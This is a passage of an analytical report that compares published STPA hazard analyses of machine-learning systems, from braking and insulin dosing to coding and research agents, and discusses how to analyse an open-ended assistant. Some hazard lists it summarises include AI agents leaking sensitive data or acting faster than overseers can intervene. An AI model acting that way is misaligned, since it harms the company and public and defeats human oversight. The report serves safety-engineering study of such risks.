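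Hazards defined as states also last, which gives people time to respond. Carlucci and colleagues wrote three constraints for each hazard: prevent the state, detect and correct it if it occurs, and recover if it has already caused a loss. The detection and correction constraint is hard to write for a momentary act, but easy to write for a state such as data being outside the company's control, because staff may be able to have the data deleted before a competitor finds them.

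Wording hazards as actions also tends to make the list longer, because one danger can result from many actions. Mylius listed 18 hazards, and many of them seem to overlap. Three of the four unsafe control actions that Mylius examined in detail are linked to the same 12 hazards. If most hazards share the same causes, separating them does little to help a company decide what to fix first.

The wording harmed the rest of the analysis less. Mylius still found the pressure to finish projects and the security team's lack of authority, although neither is an action by the agent. The control structure included the people who could shut the agent down, and the third step required Mylius to ask how each of their commands could go wrong. Analysts can therefore recover more easily from a badly worded hazard than from a missing controller, at least when the loss itself is listed.

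## How the studies compare

The table covers 17 analyses from 14 published works. "Notional" means the analysts imagined the system, and "reconstructed" means they pieced it together from documents about real systems.

| Study | System | Boundary | Losses | Sample hazard | Treatment of opacity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023 | Emergency braking | Car and model's development | Injury, damage to car or surroundings | None apart from the losses | Split into layers | Published design, simulated |
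| Kou and colleagues, 2025 | Highway driving | Car and model's whole life | Injury, damage, traffic, trust | Car does not keep a safe distance | Split into modules, with monitors | Notional |
| Senczyszyn and colleagues, 2026 | Delivery drone | Drone in flight | From death or injury to a failed mission | Drone comes too close to an obstacle | Tested from outside | Simulated |
| Jatho and colleagues, 2023 | Drug-abuse score | Patient care and developers | Injury, disparity, social harm, poorer care, coerced crime | Score leaks | Single box | Reconstructed |
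| Jatho and colleagues, 2023 | Police face recognition | Police and developers | Four to society, five to individuals | Wrongful warrant | Single box | Reconstructed |
| Rismani and colleagues, 2024 | Sepsis warning | Data, model, clinical use | Life, time, reputation, privacy, quality | Doctor diagnoses sepsis too late | People and processes | Real, not yet guiding care |
| Rismani and colleagues, 2024 | Insulin dosing | Design, device, patient care | Life, quality of life, efficiency, money | Device gives too large a dose | People and processes | Real research project |
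| Rismani and colleagues, 2024 | Image generator for storyboards | Data, demo, one filmmaker's use | Creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality, reputation | System generates an unsafe image | People and processes | Notional |
| Hagiwara and colleagues, 2026 | Diagnosis from images | Doctor and software | Patient harm, wrong treatment, lost trust, wrong diagnosis | Doctor relies too heavily on the system | Explanations for the doctor | Prototype |
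| Schulker, 2024 | Questions about military orders | Tool and its user | Decision based on faulty information | System returns a wrong answer | Box with faults | Notional |
| Crombie and Byrne, 2023 | Search of managers' reports | Tool and the managers who supply it | Unmet needs, leaked data, missed risks, cost | System overlooks an important risk | Box with faults | Real |
| Tetteh and colleagues, 2026 | AI tool for STPA | Tool, its checks, the engineer | 13, released with the code | Failed analysis goes out as if it had passed | Box with checks around it | Real, built for the study |
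| Doshi and colleagues, 2026 | Calendar agent | Model and three tools | Leaked information, late updates | Email includes private information | Limits on data flows | Notional |
| *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, 2025 | Hiking-trail guide | Assistant and everyone it affects | 145, for 20 stakeholders | Recommends trails in hazardous conditions | Controls around it | Based on a real product |
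| Barrett and colleagues, 2025 | Agent that reads suspects' chats | Agent, officer, overseers | Bombing | Unidentified threat | Overseers' beliefs | Notional |
| Mylius, 2025 | Research agent | AI company | Six, all the company's | Agent transmits sensitive data | People and processes | Notional |
| Carlucci and colleagues, 2026 | Coding agent | AI company | Secrets, integrity, reputation, revenue, legal standing, human control | AI acts faster than overseers can intervene | People and processes | Reconstructed |

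### What each boundary puts within reach

The analysts drew their system boundaries around a device in operation, a development process, an organisation or the flow of data between tools. Several analysts combined two of these.

When analysts draw the system boundary around the device, they can limit what reaches the patient or the pedestrian and add monitors, alarms and operating conditions, but they can't set constraints on the people who trained the model. In the insulin case, analysing the working device showed only that the reward function might be badly designed. When Rismani and colleagues analysed the design stage, they found that the reward might favour quick falls in glucose over the patient's long-term health, which is specific enough for a developer to act on.

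A system boundary drawn around development gives analysts control over labels, features, rewards and the decision to release, but it can leave out the product's use, as the insulin agent's design stage does.

Analysts who draw the boundary around an organisation can ask who has the authority to act. Carlucci and colleagues found four safeguards in AI companies' published material: access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated tests for security-relevant changes to code, and restricted environments for running code. In that material, the companies did not say who writes the rules each safeguard enforces. A program could therefore enforce a list of permitted commands perfectly while staff kept adding exceptions to it. Customers and the public are outside the organisation's boundary, so the analysts cannot control their precautions.

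The boundary around data flows is the narrowest and gives the firmest control, because a program can stop a private calendar entry from reaching an email regardless of what the model outputs. But the analysis leaves out the person who decided to give the agent an email tool and the harm a badly worded reply could do.

Studies that draw wider system boundaries tend to find more causes, but more of their remedies depend on people, who may not carry them out. A company that wants both broad coverage of causes and reliable remedies would be sensible to analyse the organisation first and then enforce what it can through tools.

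### From injury to intellectual property

Death or injury appears on the lists for vehicles, medical systems and police face recognition. The lists for the image generator, the military planning tool, the calendar agent and the two AI companies omit it and instead cover creativity, faulty decisions, privacy and intellectual property.

The studies considered different stakeholders, so they differ in whose reputation could be harmed. In the drug-score study, it is the patient's, which a high score may damage. In the sepsis study, it is the doctors' and the hospital's; in the storyboard study, the artist's and the developers'; and in the studies of AI companies, only the company's.

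Four lists cover only the people who own, build, use or pay for the system:

- Both lists for AI companies contain only the company's losses. Carlucci and colleagues concede that this framing "appears to understate the stakes". They note that stolen intellectual property could also mean uncontrolled proliferation, which would be a problem for society.
- The storyboard list comes from artists and developers and omits the people in the pictures.
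- The list for the search of managers' reports covers the corporation and its customers.

The chat study lists harm to the public from a bombing, but not harm to the people whose messages the agent reads. By contrast, the calendar study includes harm to colleagues who never chose to use the agent.

A study can name stakeholders without listing their losses. Rismani and colleagues identified ten stakeholders for the insulin system, from the patient to the provincial government. They recorded that caregivers want to preserve their own mental health, but did not name this in any of the four losses. In the sepsis case, parents are stakeholders, but no loss is specifically theirs. Analysts could check for such gaps at the end by asking which loss belongs to each stakeholder.

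### Ninety-eight hazards, sorted

Eleven of the studies together list 98 hazards that can be sorted by what they describe. A hazard that describes something the whole system does, such as a device giving an overdose, counts as a state because the STPA handbook accepts that wording.

| System | State of the whole system | Fault or condition of one part | Action by a person or model |
|---|---|---|---|
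| Highway driving | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Drug-abuse score | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Face recognition | 2 | 14 | 5 |
| Sepsis warning | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Insulin dosing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Image generator | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Diagnosis from images | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Planning tool and report search | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Calendar agent and trail guide | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Chat-reading, research and coding agents | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 36 | 39 | 23 |

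Only 36 of the 98 hazards clearly pass the handbook's first test, that a hazard is a state of the whole system. Some of the sorting depends on where the system boundary is drawn. If the system is the process that prepares the data, a mislabelled dataset is a state of the whole system. Counting ten of Rismani and colleagues' hazards this way would raise the first column's total to 46 and lower the second's to 29.

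Fewer hazards fail the other tests. Most hazards are linked to a loss. Vague words such as "inappropriately", "problematic" and "improper" recur, especially in the two studies by Jatho and colleagues. Five hazard lists exceed the handbook's limit of about ten: those for the drug score (11), the STPA tool (15), the research agent (18), face recognition (21) and the trail guide (50).

Loose definitions may explain some of the failures. The handbook defines a hazard as a state that *will* lead to a loss in the worst-case environment. Jatho and colleagues define it as a state that *could* lead to a loss, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* defines it as one that *may*. Rismani and colleagues call it a "potential source of harm" in their main text, although their guideline repeats the handbook's definition. A mislabelled police photograph is a hazard under the looser definitions,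 because it could lead to a wrongful arrest, but not under the handbook's, because even in the worst-case environment an investigator inside the system would have to accept the match.

A list of faulty parts also leaves out hazards that arise when no part is faulty. Barrett and colleagues stress that an AI may operate exactly as trained and still lead to hazards. The drug-score list omits one such hazard, unequal treatment based on accurate data.

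Poor wording caused the most problems when analysts turned hazards into constraints. In the diagnosis study, it led to a rule that, read literally, requires the doctor to agree with the software. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* gives "produces faulty information" as an example of a hazard, and the matching constraint requires the system either to avoid producing faulty information or to warn the user when it does. A developer could satisfy this constraint by printing the same warning under every answer, and users would soon stop reading it.

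Poor hazard wording also weakened the links between steps. Jatho and colleagues linked the choice of objective, of datasets and of features to the same ten hazards, so a developer can't tell from the links how the three choices differ. The same problem can occur when hazards are well-worded states. Carlucci and colleagues link all 11 unsafe control actions they list for the software engineer to the hazard that safeguards do not match the model's capabilities. They also link their main example, in which the safety team stops the agent too late, only to that hazard, although the hazard that the AI acts faster than overseers can intervene would fit much better.

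Badly formed hazards affected the search for unsafe control actions least, because that search starts from the commands in the control structure. Jatho and colleagues still found that doctors might turn patients away to protect their own ratings, although most of their hazards were badly formed. Omitting unequal treatment as a hazard did more harm, because no later step led them back to it.

### Five ways of dealing with opacity

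| Strategy | Where analysts used it | Does it need knowledge of the model's inside? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the model by layers or modules | Braking, highway driving | Yes, at least of its architecture | Evidence that ties a part to a failure |
| Explain outputs to the user | Diagnosis from images | The software needs access to the model; the doctor needs no such knowledge | Explanations that are correct |
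| Treat the model as a box with faults | Drug score, face recognition, drone, planning tool, report search, STPA tool | No | Tests that show when the faults occur |
| Move the boundary to people and processes | Sepsis, insulin, storyboards, agents in companies | No | Access to the organisation |
| Constrain data flows | Calendar agent | No | Correct labels, and a check on every tool call |

Only the approach by layers requires the analyst to know how the model is built, and its one worked example suggests that an analyst can easily appear to have this knowledge without having it. In that example, Qi and colleagues traced a wrong braking signal to the network's estimates of future reward. They proposed four remedies, all standard advice for reinforcement learning. One was to let the model learn from a store of past experience, but the braking agent already had two such stores, which its designers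 had built in from the start.

The other strategies depend on knowledge of something other than the model, which may be just as hard to get. Carlucci et al. and Jatho et al. did not have to interpret a network, but they worked from public documents and could not see inside the organisations they studied. However, if an organisation opened its records, an auditor could learn more from them than from a network's weights, which explain very little.

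Treating the model as a black box is the most practical of the five approaches if someone tests the model, as in the drone's wind tests. An entry such as "language model gives a non-factual response" only identifies something to test.

### Does STPA find what other methods miss?

The most direct evidence comes from the storyboard comparison. STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) each produced 47 items, but only STPA revealed that one team might give another its requirements too late. In their later guideline, Rismani and colleagues cite the comparison as evidence that STPA is more structured and takes better account of how a company organises development. The finding about late requirements supports the claim about organisation, but the equal totals are weak evidence that STPA is more structured.

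The braking study compares STPA only with DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA. Qi and colleagues rated DeepSTPA better at finding hazards but also more time-consuming, costly and difficult.

The three methods that Carlucci and colleagues applied to one coding agent complemented one another. The study doesn't show that STPA finds more than older methods, because the team ruled out fault trees, HAZOP and FMEA on methodological grounds without trying them. They compare their approach only with tests of the model alone, which they conclude would have missed their findings. That is true almost by definition, because no test of a model can reveal that a security team must wait for approval. They also report discarding two ideas from the method called FRAM, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it was ordinary software quality management. Few of the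 other studies say which findings they discarded, so readers can't tell how many false leads STPA generates.

Another gap is repeatability. Jatho and colleagues call STPA "repeatable", while Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different control structures and hazards from the same sources. They argue that this is normal for qualitative methods, which make judgements open to audit but do not remove them. Neither group had a second team repeat its work. Tetteh and colleagues measured 71% agreement on hazards, but this was between language models, not human analysts.

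The only figure based on real incidents comes from outside machine learning. Mylius cites an estimate from a Google pilot that at least four major incidents were preventable. The pilot concerned a service's reliability, and the engineers did the analysis after the fact. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many incidents the analysis would have missed.

None of the 17 analyses includes a comparable count for a learned system. A developer with a log of past incidents could produce one with little effort. Two teams who had not seen the log would analyse the system as it stood before the incidents, one using STPA and the other an older method. The developer would then count how many of the incidents each team had foreseen and how many of its warnings matched nothing in the log.

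## Whether any study analysed an open-ended assistant without narrowing it

No study found for this report analysed an open-ended assistant without narrowing it. In each of the 17 analyses, the analysts fixed a task, a group of users or a threat before they stated losses and hazards. Three further searches found no STPA of an assistant that people can use for any request. Two were of papers posted on the preprint server arXiv since January 2025, one for general-purpose chatbots and one for companion bots, and the third was a web search for analyses of ChatGPT and similar products. The searches did not cover medical databases, the news or talks at STAMP workshops, and a company could have done such an analysis without publishing it. Mylius cites a 2025 article in which Elif Ayvali applies STPA to "the broader AI development process", which might be an exception.

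Some researchers have studied general chatbots in other ways. *Unintended and Illegitimate Consequences of LLMs and Their Impact on Society* (Coester, Adler and colleagues, 2025) treats ChatGPT as a general-purpose product and builds a framework for assessing its harms, starting from the ethical principle "do no harm". *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compares companion apps with general-purpose models in the same test conversations, but focuses on users in a suicidal crisis.

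Analysts who use older hazard-analysis methods also narrow their systems. *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (Aftab, 2025) analyses medical chatbots one at a time with variants of HAZOP. For a chatbot that helps patients with diabetes in pregnancy, the hazards include an incorrect insulin dose and no dose.

### Four near misses

An open-ended assistant has no fixed task, user group or setting. Four of the STPA studies left much unspecified, but none produced a complete list of losses and hazards without fixing at least one of the three.

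| Near miss | Left open | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Image generators (Rismani and colleagues) | Company, model and, for the public demo, user and prompt | Output is a picture; losses come from artists and developers; the analysis of use covers one filmmaker's video |
| AI tools for safety engineering (Tetteh and colleagues) | Model, and the machine the engineer is analysing | Task, user and the checks around the model |
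| Coding agent (Carlucci and colleagues) | Company, model and programming task | Employer, staff and codebase; all losses are the company's |
| Control-system archetype (Barrett and colleagues) | Losses, hazards and the AI's task | A person controls a process that contains an AI already in operation |

The study of the image demo comes closest to analysing an open-ended assistant without narrowing it, because anyone can type anything into the demo. Its hazards show how difficult this is. One is that the system generates an "unsafe" image. The handbook advises against using the word "unsafe" in hazards, and the study's only example is adult content.

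Tetteh and colleagues attribute flaws such as an unlogged call, or a report emailed with errors unresolved, to "the tool that wraps the model" rather than to "any single model". Their findings should therefore still apply if the tool's owner switches to another vendor's model. The findings would be of little use for judging how the same model answers a medical question.

Carlucci and colleagues write that a real developer could follow the same procedures and change only the inputs, such as the control structure. This extends the procedures to other companies, but the inputs would still describe programmers working on a codebase.

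Barrett and colleagues' archetype is the most general of the four, but it is a template that leaves the hazard blank. They write that they are "not applying the STPA methodology" in building the general framework, and their worked example, the chat-reading agent, has a single task.

### Why STPA needs a use

The *STPA Handbook* defines a system as components that act together towards a common goal, and it requires stakeholders to name the losses before any analysis begins. A sepsis alarm has a clear goal, and a hospital can list the alarm's stakeholders. An assistant's goal is whatever the user wants at that moment. Its stakeholders include people who have never opened it, such as a pupil whose teacher uses it to mark essays, or a pensioner whom a fraudster uses it to write to.

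Because STPA assumes a worst-case environment, analysts can't state a hazard for an open-ended assistant without saying something about who is asking and why. Suppose someone asks how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous. At worst, answering helps a person who is planning an overdose, and refusing fails a parent whose child has just swallowed some. Each response leads to a loss in some environment, but the assistant has to be able to give both, so neither is a state to prevent. A chemical plant never needs to release toxic gas on a town, so its analysts can treat that release as a hazard without this difficulty.

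Each unsafe control action has to include the same information. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) divides an unsafe control action into a controller, a type, a control action and a context, as in "Computer provides Shift-to-Park cmd while vehicle is moving". A car can measure its own speed, but an assistant often has to rely on what the user says for the context that makes a reply dangerous.

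The Eclipse Trustable Software Framework's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, written for an open-source software project, makes a related point about software in general. Software alone does not usually lead to losses, because someone has to run it in a particular context, which may determine which losses apply. The losses may therefore "only have meaning at a higher level of abstraction", such as that of the vehicle in which a component runs. If analysts struggle to make a constraint specific, the glossary suggests specifying use cases as one remedy.

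This argument is strong for a bare model that other companies build into their own products, but weaker for a finished assistant. If a reply persuades someone to stop taking heart medicine, the harm follows from the conversation with no other product in between. Analysts can therefore name that loss at the level of the assistant, though they can't list every conversation that could lead to it.

### Counting the contexts

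A context can be made precise as a combination of values in the controller's process model. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* does this for a train's doors with five variables: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, whether the train is aligned with the platform, whether something is blocking the door, and whether the door is open. With two values for each variable there are 2⁵ = 32 contexts. The number of candidates an analyst has to consider is then roughly:

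candidate unsafe control actions ≈ control actions × 4 types × contexts

These figures are illustrative and don't come from any study. Suppose a calendar agent has two commands, changing an event and sending an email, and three yes-or-no questions matter: whether the message contains private information, whether the recipient is attending the event, and whether the user has confirmed. That gives 2 × 4 × 2³ = 64 candidates, which one person could check in an afternoon. Many of them can also be merged because, for instance, a message with no private information can't leak any, whoever receives it.

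Suppose an assistant's only control action is "reply", and ten variables matter, including the user's age, health, expertise and intentions, each with five possible values. That gives 1 × 4 × 5¹⁰ = 39,062,500 candidates. A full-time analyst spending one minute on each would need about 325 years.

The main obstacle is that nobody knows what the ten variables are, not the size of this number. Working through a long list with a language model would take little effort, and analysts could merge most of the rows, but they can't merge two contexts safely unless they know that the difference between them is harmless. The designers of a train door know their variables because the controller needs them to decide when to open the door. For an assistant, the variable that matters might be an allergy the user never mentioned.

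Analysts could make some progress by dividing "reply" into narrower actions, such as refusing, asking a question, giving instructions and sending the user to a doctor. The handbook recommends such precision and warns against labelling every control action "Commands". Sending someone to a doctor depends on relatively few facts, so its contexts would be manageable, but giving instructions would remain almost as open-ended as "reply".

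Analysing even a much narrower system can produce more detail than analysts can use. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help generate about 250 loss scenarios for the coding agent, which had seven control actions. They found these "far too granular" and had another instance of the model group them into about 30 general ones.

### "Output contributes to harm"

Analysts could try to avoid all these contexts by wording a hazard so broadly that it covers every use. The trouble is that such a hazard says very little:

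| Hazard | What a developer could test | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Output contributes to harm | Nothing, until someone defines harm | Every use |
| User relies on false information | Accuracy on selected topics | Every factual question, however trivial |
| User with symptoms of a stroke delays calling an ambulance because of a reply | Replies to descriptions of a stroke | One medical use |

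The hazard "Output contributes to harm" has the same fault as the handbook's "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight". Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that output must not contribute to harm, which developers already accept but can't check. The coding-agent study uses similar wording for an unsafe control action in which overseers fail to replace the agent's output when it "is producing harmful output". This doesn't tell overseers which output to replace.

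Under the hazard about false information, a wrong release date for a film and a wrong dose of a drug count as the same hazard, so the developer has to choose topics before testing anything. That choice also narrows the analysis, but at a later stage and perhaps without anyone writing it down.

A hazard can apply to every use of a system and still be specific. For example, aircraft that come too close together are in danger on any route. None of the studies proposes a comparable measure for an assistant's replies.

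### Broad losses, refined later

The handbook could support analysing an assistant as a whole. It advises analysts to begin with a few abstract hazards, divide them into sub-hazards if necessary, and revise the list as they learn more. They need only one controller, one control action and one controlled process to start identifying unsafe control actions. An assistant that replies to a user arguably meets that minimum.

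STPA can also handle broad losses. *E-LENS* (2025) uses STPA to assess the ethics of AI systems and lists as an advantage that analysts can adapt its definition of loss to many fields. Barrett and colleagues suggest that losses could be as large as economic collapse or human extinction. A provider could quite easily agree on a list that includes death or injury, loss of money, loss of privacy and a few others.

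Analysing an open-ended assistant becomes difficult when analysts refine the hazards. The handbook refines "Aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" into ten sub-hazards by identifying what has to be controlled to prevent it, namely deceleration, acceleration and steering. These sub-hazards work for any airport because every aircraft moves in the same few ways. If analysts ask what has to be controlled to stop an assistant's users from being injured, the answers are medical advice, instructions for repairing a boiler, conversations about suicide and so on, each of which is a separate use or threat. Starting broadly is still worthwhile because it gives the later analyses a common list of losses, but analysts still have to narrow those analyses to particular uses or threats.

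### A broad list without a control structure

Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, show how far a general list can go. They work at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and wanted to help developers of chatbots for the public, including those that government agencies run. They searched a database of news reports about AI for "chatbot" or "LLM", found 135 incidents and kept 52 in which something the system wrote had led, or could have led, to harm. They sorted these into ten categories:

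- Seven concern what the chatbot writes: false information, commitments the operator did not intend, information that helps people do dangerous or illegal things, bad advice, leaks, toxic content and biased recommendations.
- Three concern the chatbot's apparent role as a person or partner: taking on an unsuitable role, forming emotional bonds, and serving as an object of fantasy or abuse.

This list is broad, short and based on real events. A provider could use it to check whether an STPA had missed a whole kind of danger, but it has two weaknesses as a list of hazards.

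First, some categories are hazards in one product and the purpose of another. Companion apps, for example, exist to create the emotional bond that would be a fault in a tax office's chatbot. Analysts of a companion app would need a narrower hazard, such as a user who depends on the app and has stopped seeing other people. Stanley and Lettie recognise the general point, writing that risks and mitigations need grounding in "specific use cases".

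The other weakness is the lack of a control structure. The category "false information" includes both the case of a lawyer who cited legal sources that ChatGPT had invented and that of a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot misinformed about refunds. The lawyer lost a job, and the airline had to pay damages. The airline's website gave the correct policy on another page. A control structure, unlike the category alone, would prompt analysts to ask who was responsible for keeping the chatbot consistent with the website, and how that person would learn of a wrong answer.

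Stanley and Lettie instead match risks to safeguards at six stages of a conversation, from processing the user's message to displaying the reply. Their approach comes from the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and harm gets through when the holes line up. The handbook presents STAMP as an alternative to accident models such as Swiss cheese. Layers of safeguards can reduce harm, but a list of them won't show, for example, that two departments each thought the other was checking the refund policy.

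### The provider as the system

Analysts could also draw the system boundary around the company that offers the assistant, as Mylius and Carlucci and colleagues did for agents that companies use internally. Whatever people ask the assistant, the company controls the training and filters and decides whether to release or withdraw a model.

With this boundary, a hazard can be both general and meaningful. One example is a model version staying in service, unchanged and uninvestigated, after the company has received reports linking it to a serious injury. This hazard applies equally to advice about medicine and advice about boiler repairs. It is a state of the whole system, the company can prevent it, and an auditor could measure how many days it lasted.

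But this kind of hazard begins only after someone may have been hurt. It also depends on feedback that the company may never receive, because a conversation usually ends before the user acts on it, and a family may not know that a relative was asking an assistant for advice. To prevent the first injury, analysts would need hazards about what the assistant tells people, and they would again face the problem of choosing topics.

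They would also have to add losses to users and the public, which both published analyses of AI companies left out.

### One analysis for each class of use

It would be more practical to divide the assistant's uses into classes, such as health, money, schoolwork, software and companionship, and carry out an STPA for each. Each class would have recognisable stakeholders and hazards. Mylius expects that analysts could reuse or adapt many parts of an STPA across threats, deployments and possibly products. For an assistant, much of the provider's control structure would stay the same, including the teams that set filters, monitor conversations and withdraw models, so analysts would mainly have to change the hazards and contexts.

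Nobody has shown how much work this would save, and Mylius recommends analysing more threats to find out. The saving matters because Tetteh and colleagues think the effort STPA requires limits its use more than doubts about its value do. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* adds that developers of machine-learning products seldom try to anticipate hazards.

A provider also cannot list every class in advance. Coester and colleagues argue that it is impossible in principle to predict how people will use an innovative technology. A provider could instead study what people ask and add classes as new uses appear. This would leave the newest uses unanalysed for a time, but it would be better than waiting for a complete list.

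Conversations that move between classes are harder to handle. A student might ask for help with a chemistry essay, mention not having slept for days, and then ask how much of a drug is fatal. The last question could look like part of the essay in an analysis of schoolwork, but in an analysis of mental health it would be an emergency, though only if the assistant connected it with the earlier remark. The provider would need something, probably another model, to decide which class's constraints apply at each point. That decision would itself be a control action, so analysts would have to consider what happens when it is wrong or too late.
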